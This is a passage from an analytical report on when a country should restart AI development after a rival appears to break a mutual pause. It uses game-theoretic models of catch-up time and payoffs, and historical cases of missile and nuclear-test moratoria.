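The term *δG* ÷ *a* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the start. If diffusion is 3.9 times as fast and closes about 13% of the gap each month, the catch-up time is ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132, or about 12 months. (The full model needs a lower diffusion rate to give the same answer, because research there speeds up as models improve and computing capacity grows.)

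While both sides comply, the gap between them stays the same, but the later a follower breaks the pause, the faster it could catch up. Gan assumes that installed computing capacity doubles every six months throughout the pause, and that quadrupling the computing used for research doubles research speed. The speed at which a side could do research therefore doubles with each year of the pause.

| When the follower breaks the pause | Catch-up time in the main calibration | Catch-up time if the follower has as much compute as the leader |
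|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 months | 4.4 months |
| After one year | 8.61 months | 2.37 months |
| After two years | 5.74 months | 1.22 months |

In the last column, the follower is still six months behind, but it relies entirely on its own research, whose contribution doesn't shrink as the gap narrows.

The leader keeps its position only if

detection delay + restart time < catch-up time.

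If the agreed pause is due to end before the leader could respond, the relevant period is the time left in the pause. A government that set its standards at the start of the pause might think it could safely take ten months to detect a breach, since the follower needs twelve to catch up. If the breach came a year later, the follower would already be ahead by the time the government found out.

### What each side gains and risks

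Gan assigns a payoff to each outcome to assess whether either country would want to cheat. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Full strategic control is worth 4, and the two countries share it equally unless one gets away with a breach. Gan multiplies this value by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and subtracts the cost of developing AI or pausing.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
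|---|---|---|
| It trains in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while its rival trains | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that discovers a breach in time gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it doesn't, so its threat to restart is believable. That threat can also deter the breach. If the chance of discovery in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* on average, which falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when *p* is about 32%. This partly answers Hendrycks and colleagues, since neither side has to threaten force and monitoring can be far from perfect. But at that level of monitoring, a side that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

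These payoffs hold only if the restart comes in time. If it comes too late, the side that cheated keeps its payoff of 3.2, so a slow response loses both the leader's position and the deterrent. A mistaken restart lowers both sides' payoffs from 2.5 to 1.0, and how sure Arden should be before taking that risk is a separate calculation.

In Gan's simulations of the danger to everyone, which use a different set of probabilities, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. A 12-month mutual pause, with safety research continuing on both sides, lowers it to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. The comparison matters more than the levels, because one of the main inputs is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that full-speed development would carry a 75% risk. The results also assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger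 from the other's AI. If both programmes instead run to completion, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79% rather than 7%.

### How far to trust the model

Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario rather than estimates of real countries, and some of the results change a lot with the inputs. When the payoffs use the simulated 80% risk from a race instead of the milder 40%, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after it discovers a breach, because a second racing programme would add too much danger. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. Even a quick response can therefore be useless if both sides know that a race would probably be a disaster.

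In the calibration, waiting too long does not by itself cost the leader the race. A leader that waits out an entire 36-month pause while its rival cheats from the first day falls behind, but it restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. It can catch up because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from, and the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. Missing the response window is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps for a crippling cyberattack, before the leader passes it again. A follower with as much computing as the leader would be harder to pass.

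The calculation also changes if the side that cheats is already ahead. If American companies are ahead, the American government would watch for China to catch up, while China would watch for the United States to pull further away. Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader. In an alternative version, the breach becomes decisive once the leader has made as much progress as it would in the first 12 months at full speed. Because computing grows, the follower's time to respond then falls to 7.02 months if the breach comes after one year of the pause, and to 3.86 months if it comes after two.

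In Gan's game, every discovery of a breach is correct and public, so there are no false alarms. The game can help Arden work out how long it can wait, but not whether Brevia's announcement is a good enough reason to stop waiting.

### How quickly a data centre can go up

Gan's catch-up times start when the follower resumes work, so they leave out any time it first spends on construction. Finke, citing Epoch AI, reports that the fastest build of a frontier data centre took around four months, and that the fastest planned site of about a gigawatt would take 12 months. Finke uses these figures to choose a notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement. In Finke's scenario, the country already has its chips when it starts building, so a country that still had to order them would need longer.

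Most sites take longer to build than the fastest ones. The first building at Abilene took about sixteen months, and Brevia expects its first halls to take two years. Hiding or protecting a site adds time. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre can take three to five times as long as an ordinary one.

But Brevia may not need a new site. The United States and China, for example, already have the hardware to complete a frontier training run in weeks. Catching up still takes months because the follower also has to do the research needed for a better model.

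### A breach in month 24

Suppose Arden leads and Brevia is six months behind, as in Gan's main calibration, and the pause has no fixed end. In month 24, Brevia decides to break out. Arden needs three months to detect the breakout and two more to restart.

If Brevia uses chips it already has, it catches up with Arden after 5.74 months. Arden resumes work after five months, about three weeks earlier.

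If Brevia first needs a new site that takes four months to build, Arden has about 3.9 months to spare, provided that its three months of detection begin when construction does. Simply adding four months to Arden's earlier margin would give about 4.7, which is slightly too high because computing capacity keeps growing during construction. Brevia now starts training in month 28, and solving Gan's equation for that date gives a catch-up time of about 4.9 months instead of 5.74.

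| | Existing chips | New site built in 4 months | Gigawatt site built in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevia starts training | Month 24 | Month 28 | Month 36 |
| Catch-up time from then | 5.7 months | 4.9 months | 3.5 months |
| Brevia draws level | Month 29.7 | Month 32.9 | Month 39.5 |
| Time to spare if Arden starts investigating in month 24 | 0.7 months | 3.9 months | 10.5 months |
| Time to spare if Arden starts investigating when training begins | 0.7 months | None | None, 1.5 months too late |

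A plan that requires construction therefore gives Arden time to wait, but only if Arden uses that time to prepare. If it ignores a twelve-month building project and begins its investigation on the day training starts, it will respond too late. If it spends the year getting inspectors into the halls and preparing its own laboratories, it may be able to detect the training within weeks and restart almost at once, so it can keep the pause until Brevia begins to train.

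Being ready to restart also makes the pause last longer. Monitoring has to become more intensive as the catch-up time shrinks, and eventually it costs more than the pause is worth to the two sides. At Gan's baseline price for monitoring, that happens in month 10.9 if a restart takes two months, and in month 18.9 if a restart is immediate. The pause in this example could reach month 24 only with cheaper monitoring. At half the price, it could last until month 25.4 with a two-month restart. Brevia might mistake Arden's preparations for a plan to leave, so Arden would probably do better to explain them in advance.

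Arden could also slow Brevia's catch-up without training anything. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3. Better protection of Arden's research secrets might therefore gain more time than a limit on Brevia's new chips, if Brevia depends on diffusion as heavily as the follower in the model does. If Brevia instead has as much computing as Arden and relies on its own research, a breach in month 24 succeeds in 1.22 months, and Arden's response, which takes five months, comes almost four months too late.

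In all these versions, Arden has the least time if Brevia breaks the pause by training on its existing chips, which it can do without announcing anything. Restarting whenever Brevia publishes a building plan would do little to protect Arden against this breach. Faster detection would help much more. If Arden could find out within one month, rather than three, that Brevia had resumed training on its existing chips, Arden's time to spare in the main calibration would rise from about three weeks to nearly three months.

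## What is lost by restarting on an announcement alone?

If Arden restarts as soon as Brevia publishes its $400 billion plan, it can't be late in responding to that plan, but it will usually be responding to a rival that intended to keep the pause. On the numbers assumed earlier, this is true of 450 of every 510 rivals that announce such a plan. In those cases, Arden would give up the safety that further months of pause would have brought, and Brevia would start training as well. Even before anyone restarts, a rule that allows restarts on announcements gives people who dislike the pause an easy way to end it and gives both governments a reason to hide their plans.

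### Less time for safety research

In Gan's model, the safety research that continues during the pause makes every later AI system less dangerous. A year of this research at the normal rate cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If the pause collapses, Arden keeps what it has already learned but loses the remaining months of research under the pause.

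Those months reduce risk most near the beginning of a pause. In Gan's simulations, a second year of pause lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and a third year by only about 5 more, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Restarting on a false alarm in month 12 of a planned two-year pause therefore gives up about four times as much risk reduction as restarting on one in month 24 of a three-year pause. Waiting is also least risky for Arden in the early months, because Brevia would then need longest to catch up.

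A restart also does not return the two countries to where they stopped. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so the work the leader had left, which would have taken 18 months at full speed when the pause began, would take 11.2 months after a year. That leaves less time to negotiate a second halt.

The agreement may also have required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulations, this lowers the remaining risk by 22% for a 12-month pause and 39% for a 24-month one. When the pause ends, the requirement ends too, and any inspectors would probably leave. The follower then goes back to its own safety programme, which makes progress half as fast.

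### The rival restarts too

Arden would see its restart as defensive, but Brevia would see a rival training more capable models. This problem is common because, as Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He argues that when a state reacts quickly and severely to a rival's arms, the money spent on weapons matters less than the lost benefits of cooperation and the greater danger of needless arms races and wars. The larger these losses are, the more reason a state has to wait for fairly unambiguous evidence before reacting.

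Governments often fail to see that they look threatening. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty where Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear it. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was a sign of guilt. If Arden's ministers thought the same way, they would take Brevia's alarm at their restart as evidence that Brevia had been planning a breach.

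A government deciding whether to restart might also leave the best outcome out of its comparison. In 1903 a British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis points out that it left out the possibility that neither would build. A cabinet paper in Arden would have the same fault if it compared restarting first with restarting second but omitted the possibility that both sides would keep the pause.

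Once Arden and Brevia are both training, they may find it hard to stop again. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. But if the firms can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will give up first. Arden and Brevia could end up in the same position after a false alarm.

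Jervis also warns of the opposite mistake, underestimating a threat. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. The security dilemma therefore gives Arden a reason to want better evidence about Brevia, but not to assume that Brevia is harmless.

### Ending the pause with a press release

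Some people in Brevia might be glad to see Arden restart. A chipmaker may be losing sales while nobody is allowed to train, and a minister may want weapons that the pause rules out. If an announced plan is enough to release Arden from the pause, either of them could release it just by announcing one.

Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), study this kind of interference by adding a third party to their model of an arms race. The third party can only talk in public, but it knows how its own government is leaning, which the rival does not. Its words can therefore be informative, even though everyone knows that it wants its own country to be aggressive and the rival to hold back.

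Suppose each of two countries gains 1 if it alone is training and loses 6 if it alone stays paused. Restarting also brings a separate loss, known only to that country's government and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. With no third party, a government restarts if this separate loss is below 2. Each government therefore stays paused 80% of the time, and the pause survives 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

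Now suppose Brevia has a chipmaker that knows its government's cost. The chipmaker makes a provocative announcement only when that cost is between about 2.2 and 4. In that range, the government would keep the pause if it felt secure but would restart if it expected Arden to. Arden hears the announcement and concludes that Brevia is about to restart. Arden then restarts too unless its own cost is above 6, so it restarts 60% of the time. Brevia's government expects this response and restarts.

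The chipmaker makes an announcement in only 18% of cases, yet the pause now survives just 46% of the time, partly because Arden also reacts when the chipmaker says nothing. Arden then learns that Brevia's government is not one of the nervous ones that would have kept the pause if left alone. A larger share of the remaining possible governments will restart anyway, so Arden becomes slightly more likely to restart too. Both governments would be better off without the chipmaker, even if Brevia's always meant to restart, because it would prefer that Arden didn't.

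It would be natural for Arden and Brevia to agree to ignore such talk. Baliga and Sjöström give three reasons why this is difficult:

- A government that suggests staying calm may be about to restart and hoping to trick the other.
- Every government wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, so the suggestion reveals nothing about its plans.
- A leader who doesn't react may look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström think Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 election partly because of how he handled the hostage crisis in Iran.

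Baliga and Sjöström's real examples are acts rather than press releases. Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000 helped to set off the Second Intifada and derail the peace process. They say militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

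Even in theory, a third party's provocation works only if being left behind hurts a country more than racing alone helps it. A chipmaker that misjudged its own government could also end up with Arden training and Brevia still paused, the outcome it least wants. That risk is greatest when relations are calm. But a written rule that frees Arden whenever anyone in Brevia announces a large project would make provocation much easier, because the chipmaker would no longer have to frighten anybody. Limiting the rule to official statements would take this power from the chipmaker but leave it with the minister.

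Provocations would also make announcements less informative. In the earlier example, Brevia had a 0.5 probability of announcing a big computing plan if it meant to keep the pause, and 0.6 if it meant to break it. If companies and ministers who wanted to end the pause raised the 0.5 to 0.6, Arden would learn nothing from the announcement, and its estimate would stay at 10%.

### Plans that nobody publishes

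Governments that suffer for publishing their plans tend to publish less, as China did with Made in China 2025. Chen's *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?* counted more than 1,400 articles about the plan in *People's Daily* and the news agency Xinhua between 2015 and 2017. Coverage almost stopped on 17 May 2018, two months after a critical American trade report and two weeks after trade talks had failed, and only about 40 articles appeared in the following year. Three state media journalists told Reuters they had been instructed not to use the plan's name, while two others said they had received no such instruction (*Facing US blowback, Beijing softens ‘Made in China 2025’ message*, 2018). A diplomat told Reuters that he or she expected China to continue the plan but talk about it differently.

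China did carry on, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) found that it had broadly met its goals in about half of the ten sectors. Foreign governments lost little warning here because an advisory body had already published more than 250 detailed targets in 2015. They would have lost much more if China had expected the reaction and never published the targets.

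For example, Chinese institutes stopped sending data to TOP500, the main ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, because relations with the United States had worsened, according to a Chinese scientist quoted by the South China Morning Post. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, told the same newspaper that China might already have three machines of the newest class. He speculated that it kept quiet because holding first place could provoke more American restrictions. In June 2026 a Chinese machine entered the list for the first time, at number one (TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026)).

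The new machine, LineShine, would be a poor choice for training AI. The Associated Press reports in *For the first time since 2017, it’s China, not the U.S* (2026) that it has none of the graphics chips AI developers normally use. Even at the speed it reached in TOP500's test of lower-precision arithmetic, it would need almost five months for a training run of 10^26 operations. The first two buildings at Abilene could complete the same run in about a week. So the ranking had left out the fastest computer of its kind, but that computer was not a leading AI data centre.

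In both cases China was responding to tariffs or to limits on technology, and no pause was at stake. Still, if fear of tariffs was enough to silence a government, fear of setting off an AI race probably would be too. A government that meant to keep the pause would have the most to lose by speaking, and so the strongest reason to stay silent.

The silence would also be uneven, since permits and company filings would still reveal much of what American companies planned.

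Having less information may not always be worse, however. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that are racing to build a dangerous technology and can go faster by being less careful. If each learns how capable the other is, they compete less and take more care when their capabilities are far apart, but both cut corners to win when they are close. In this model, open knowledge is safer than secrecy on balance unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

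In the extreme case where the stronger side is certain to win, and full safety would use up one unit of capability, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is its lead divided by the share of the prize it would lose if its rival won. If that share is 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 units ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster if it wins, and a leader that is only 0.09 units ahead accepts a 90% chance.

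Emery-Xu and colleagues find both patterns in history. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, when the two countries were close in the space race, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, and no rival raced to match it.

That result is about capabilities during a race, whereas Arden needs to know about plans during a pause. Nobody is training yet, so nobody can win by training carelessly, and Brevia's plans are useful mainly because they give Arden time to investigate. If the pause collapsed and the two countries were close in capability, it might be safer for neither to know exactly how good the other's models were. That is a reason to be careful about publishing test results, but not a reason to push governments into hiding their building projects.

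### How sure should a government be before it restarts?

Arden can weigh a false alarm against a late response by giving each outcome a value. Let *C* be the value to Arden of a pause that both sides keep, *R* the value of an open race, and *S* the value of waiting while Brevia advances. Let *q* be the chance that Brevia means to break the pause, and *p* the chance that a later warning will reach Arden in time if Brevia does mean to break it.

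If Arden restarts now, Brevia follows, and Arden gets *R* whatever Brevia had intended. If Arden waits and Brevia keeps the pause, Arden gets *C*. If Arden waits and Brevia breaks the pause, Arden gets *R* when the later warning comes in time and *S* when it doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth

(1 − *q*) × *C* + *q* × [*pR* + (1 − *p*) × *S*].

Restarting pays only if *R* is larger than this, which means that

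*q* > (*C* − *R*) ÷ [(*C* − *R*) + (1 − *p*) × (*R* − *S*)].

Here *C* − *R* is what Arden loses through a false alarm, and *R* − *S* is what it loses through a late response. This threshold is an original calculation and does not appear in Gan's paper, but Gan's illustrative payoffs supply values for it: *C* = 2.5, *R* = 1.0 and *S* = 0.6. With no hope of a later warning,

1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 0.4) ≈ 79%.

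Arden should then be at least 79% sure of a breach before it restarts. If the chance of a later warning is 32%, which in Gan's game is just enough to deter a breach, the threshold rises to about 85%. It falls to 20% if Arden thinks falling behind would be ruinous and sets *S* at −5.

| Value of falling behind (*S*) | No later warning | 32% chance of a warning in time | 90% chance of a warning in time |
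|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (Gan's figure) | 79% | 85% | 97% |
| −0.2 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 56% | 65% | 93% |
| −5 (ruinous) | 20% | 27% | 71% |

Brevia's computing plan raised Arden's estimate from 10% to only 12%, which is below every figure in the table. With no later warning, 12% would justify restarting only if a late response were about seven and a half times as bad as a false alarm, which means an *S* of roughly −10.

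An official statement that Brevia was no longer bound raised the estimate to 77%. That is more than enough to justify restarting if *S* is −5 and Arden expects no later warning. With Gan's payoffs the threshold is 79%, but the difference is too small to matter when all the inputs are guesses. Arden might wait even after such a statement because, in Gan's example, falling behind (0.6) is only slightly worse than racing (1.0), while a kept pause (2.5) is much better than either.

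A government that starts out more suspicious will reach any threshold sooner. If Arden had begun at 30%, the computing plan would have raised its estimate to 34%, but Arden would already have been above the 20% threshold, so the plan would not be its real reason for restarting. With a threshold of 20%, this announcement changes the right decision only if Arden's earlier estimate was between about 17% and 20%. With a threshold of 79%, the range is about 76% to 79%.

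### What early and late responders disagree about

People who want to respond early and people who want to wait may agree about what Brevia's announcement means. They disagree largely about how bad it would be to fall behind (*S*) and whether Arden would find out in time (*p*).

Jervis describes several older disputes over whether a state could safely wait before acting against a possible threat. When the United States debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country was safe enough to survive a temporary Soviet lead. Its supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear, because it was an island and politically stable. Austria had strong neighbours and might be in grave danger by then, so it wanted to act sooner.

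Hendrycks and colleagues see falling far behind in AI as a threat to a state's survival, which in effect sets *S* very low. They belong with the early responders, at least once a rival's project is under way. If AI research compounded rapidly, both *S* and *p* would be lower, because the rival would gain more from each month and Arden would have fewer months in which to notice. Arden has more reason to wait if progress is slower or if it can recover a lost lead, as the leader does in Gan's calibration.

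If Arden sets *S* at −5, it considers falling behind Brevia far worse than the catastrophe that the pause is meant to prevent. On Gan's scale, a catastrophe that destroys everything a country values is worth 0, or −0.2 after subtracting the losses from pausing. If Arden considers the two outcomes equally bad, it still needs to be 56% sure before it restarts without hope of a later warning. Some people would set *S* higher still, because they consider falling behind less bad than the catastrophe. Baliga and Sjöström quote Bertrand Russell, who argued that Communist domination would be a lesser evil than the extinction of humanity.

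The formula also assumes that an open race is better than falling behind. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values chosen for survival (1) and strategic control (4). If a country valued survival at more than 3 and everything else stayed the same, *R* would be lower than *S*. The country would then do better to stay paused even if it were certain of a breach, as the leader would in Gan's higher-risk version. Its threat to restart would therefore deter nobody. Jervis calls this situation Chicken.

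Arden can influence *p* more than *S*, mainly by sending inspectors and preparing its own laboratories while it waits. Jervis similarly argues that inspection makes cooperation easier because it gives warning, though it can't guarantee that a rival will stay peaceful. Even if *S* is −5, a 93% chance of a timely warning would justify waiting after Brevia's official statement.

If a trigger based on announcements teaches Brevia to hide its plans, Arden will have less evidence about Brevia and should restart when it is less sure of a breach. Suppose this secrecy cuts Arden's chance of a timely warning from 90% to 32%. If Arden sets *S* at −5, it should then restart when it is 27% sure of a breach, whereas before it should have waited until it was 71% sure.

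## What happened when governments acted on announced weapons plans?

How sure Arden should be before it restarts depends on values that nobody can measure, but several governments have faced similar choices over a rival's statements about missiles, nuclear tests or battleships. In four of the five cases below, at least one side had promised some restraint. In the missile gap of the late 1950s, neither side had, so that case shows only the harm that can come from believing a rival's statements.

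### Russia's missile moratorium

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had broken the ban with a cruise missile called the 9M729. Vladimir Putin then promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American-made ones arrived there. Washington and its NATO allies rejected the offer almost at once on the grounds that Russia had already deployed the 9M729 (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*), and they never made a matching promise.

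In July 2024 the Biden administration announced that from 2026 it would temporarily station a unit in Germany with ground-launched Tomahawk cruise missiles and other long-range weapons. Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* reports that Putin responded by threatening to abandon Russia's missile moratorium. Russia abandoned it on 4 August 2025, before any of the American missiles had reached Germany. The Foreign Ministry cited American progress on "openly declared plans" and named the German deployment in particular, according to the Associated Press' *Russia will no longer abide by self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles* (2025). The ministry said the situation was "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, as quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium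 on deployment of short, intermediate-range missiles*.

The ministry could also point to past deployments. The US Army had taken its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines in 2024 and to exercises in Australia in July 2025. But Putin's 2019 terms applied region by region, so a launcher in the Philippines released Russia from its moratorium only in Asia. In Europe, Moscow could cite the German plan and a 2023 exercise in which the US Navy took a related launcher to a Danish island. Russia nevertheless dropped the moratorium everywhere.

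Moscow gave up its moratorium in August 2025, but the American deployment to Germany never took place. In May 2026 the Trump administration moved to withdraw about 5,000 troops from Germany and "effectively shelved" the missile plan, according to *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (Höller, 2026).

Russia's reaction may have helped to stop the deployment. In June 2026 ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) relayed a report that Pentagon officials were worried about provoking Russia. The Chinese news site ifeng, which traced the report to Politico, added that the United States may also have been short of missiles, having fired thousands of Tomahawks and Patriots in the first weeks of its war with Iran. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had already said in May that the Americans did not have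 enough for themselves. If the shortage was the main reason, the United States would have stopped the deployment even if Russia had not reacted.

In July, Merz announced that Germany would buy its own Tomahawks. *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (Reuters, 2026) cites German government sources as saying that Washington had promised to approve the sale of the missiles and Typhon launchers in August. Putin's terms covered American-made missiles, so they would apply to these Tomahawks even though Germany would own them. Russia may therefore still face the missiles it objected to, though later.

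The German plan was probably more of a pretext than a reason. Putin had called for Russia to start producing such missiles again in late June 2024, almost two weeks before the German plan became public. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine that November, and three days before the moratorium ended, Putin said serial production had begun. By June 2026, Oreshniks were in Belarus, according to ifeng. Russia also had little to lose by waiting, because it already had missiles it could deploy soon after the first American ones arrived.

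### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. Each government announced its own suspension without signing an agreement, and made it depend on what the others did. The arrangement closely resembled a reciprocal pause, but it had no inspectors.

The 1958 nuclear test moratorium survived a breach in its first week. The test-ban talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union held tests on 1 and 3 November. President Eisenhower said these tests had released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would continue to hold back for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing for almost three years. That pause would have been lost if the November tests had automatically restarted American testing.

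On 29 December 1959, with the latest American pledge not to test about to expire, Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet government had pledged that August not to test unless the Western powers did so first, and it kept to that position. If it had instead treated Eisenhower's statement as grounds to resume on New Year's Day, it would have been acting on a false alarm, because the United States held no test for another twenty months.

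Eisenhower had now said twice that the United States was no longer bound, and both times it kept to the pause. This suggests that governments that intend to stay in a pause make such statements more than 1% of the time, perhaps to keep the option of leaving while they negotiate. The earlier estimate of a 40% chance of a breach after such a statement is therefore more realistic than the estimate of 77%.

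On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. It blamed Western rearmament, the crisis over Berlin and the nuclear tests of France, which had never joined the moratorium. It could argue that France's tests released it from its pledge because France was a Western power. But France had first tested in February 1960, and the Soviet Union had waited eighteen months to object in this way. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who argued against resuming tests, later described how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told his weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume. The public reasons therefore look largely like pretexts, and the announcement came at least seven weeks after the decision.

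The Joint Chiefs of Staff had pressed President Kennedy since the spring to resume testing, partly because they suspected secret Soviet tests. A panel of scientists found no proof of secret tests and saw no urgent need to resume. Kennedy held back even after the Soviet announcement, and on 3 September he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests. He ordered American tests on 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion, and limited them to the laboratory and underground.

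The United States lost very little by waiting six days after the Soviet announcement before Kennedy gave his order. It lost much more time because it wasn't ready to test. The first American underground test took place on 15 September, but tests in the atmosphere did not begin until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet one. By then the Soviet Union had completed a series of more than 50 tests in about nine weeks, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at around 50 megatons.

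In March 1962 Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. He did not think the Soviet series had already changed the balance of power, but warned that another might if the West made no progress of its own. The United States was less exposed because it had carried out roughly twice as many tests as the Soviet Union before 1958. A country level with its rival would have had more reason to worry about those eight months. It could have shortened them by keeping its test sites and equipment ready, without exploding anything.

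### Threats to resume nuclear testing since October 2025

All five original nuclear powers have had testing moratoria since 1996, when they signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has still not entered into force. On 29 October 2025, shortly after Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" and that the process would begin immediately.

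It was unclear what Trump meant. CSIS's *Russia’s Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling* lists four activities that people call nuclear testing. One is an explosion large enough for distant seismometers to detect. Another is a tiny explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Washington also counts as a violation. The United States already carries out the other two, which are experiments that stop short of such a reaction and flights of missiles without nuclear warheads. Within days the US Energy Secretary said the tests would involve no nuclear explosions, but Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, did not think the administration had settled the matter.

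Putin discussed the post with the Russian Security Council on 5 November, in a meeting much like the one Arden's cabinet would need to have. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, admitted that Washington had given no official explanation but believed the Americans intended to test. Sergei Shoigu, the council's secretary, found American plans unclear. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, diplomats had asked Washington what Trump meant, and the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, wanted to start preparing full-scale tests at once. The head of foreign intelligence said the Americans had declined to give a substantive answer.

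Putin chose the mildest option. He asked for proposals on possible first steps towards preparing a test, and repeated that Russia would test only if the United States did so first (Associated Press, *Putin tells officials to submit plans for possibly resuming nuclear tests*, 2025). His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the next day that Russia was still assessing whether it needed to prepare at all (TASS, *Russia's objectives in considering nuclear tests should be understood*). The Kremlin seldom publishes transcripts of these meetings, and CSIS thinks it staged this one as a signal. Even so, Russia kept an actual US test as its condition for testing, and used the time to find out more.

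Gerasimov argued for early preparation because getting ready for a nuclear test would take Russia between several months and several years, depending on the kind of test. But the United States plans on 36 months to prepare a full explosive test, so Russia would probably have had plenty of warning even if it had waited to prepare. A very small test might need much less preparation.

In 2026 American officials focused less on what their rivals might do and more on tests they had allegedly already carried out. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a February speech in which Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that Trump had been referring to secret tests by Russia and China. DiNanno accused China of exploding a device on 22 June 2020 and hiding the evidence. Eleven days after the speech, another official, Christopher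 Yeaw, said that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests to match those of its rivals, according to *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026). China called the accusation a lie meant to excuse an American return to testing.

The test-ban organisation in Vienna could not settle the dispute. It had recorded two seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart, but both were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the size at which its network can identify a nuclear explosion. Inspectors could probably learn more by visiting the site, but the treaty allows such visits only after it enters into force.

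Neither side has backed down since. Yeaw argued in August that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations (Salem (2026), in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). On 24 September Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, said that Trump's order was "not just words" but a direct threat to the moratorium, according to the state broadcaster RT. She added that Russia was still observing the moratorium, and Vesti reports that she repeated Putin's promise to respond to actual tests. Six days later the United States set off an underground chemical explosion at its old test site in Nevada. NNSA said that its purpose was to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. If Russia had set a less careful condition for resuming tests, it might have taken the explosion for the start of the programme that Trump had announced.

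As of 9 October 2026, no state was openly violating the test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). On 15 November, the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov still spoke of new tests only as a possibility, to which Russia would respond (Moscow 24). The United States and China have begun to discuss visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). Trump said in October that a proposed meeting with Putin and Xi would be about "weapons and denuclearization" (Arms Control Association, *How Appeasing Putin Heightens Nuclear Dangers*, 2026).

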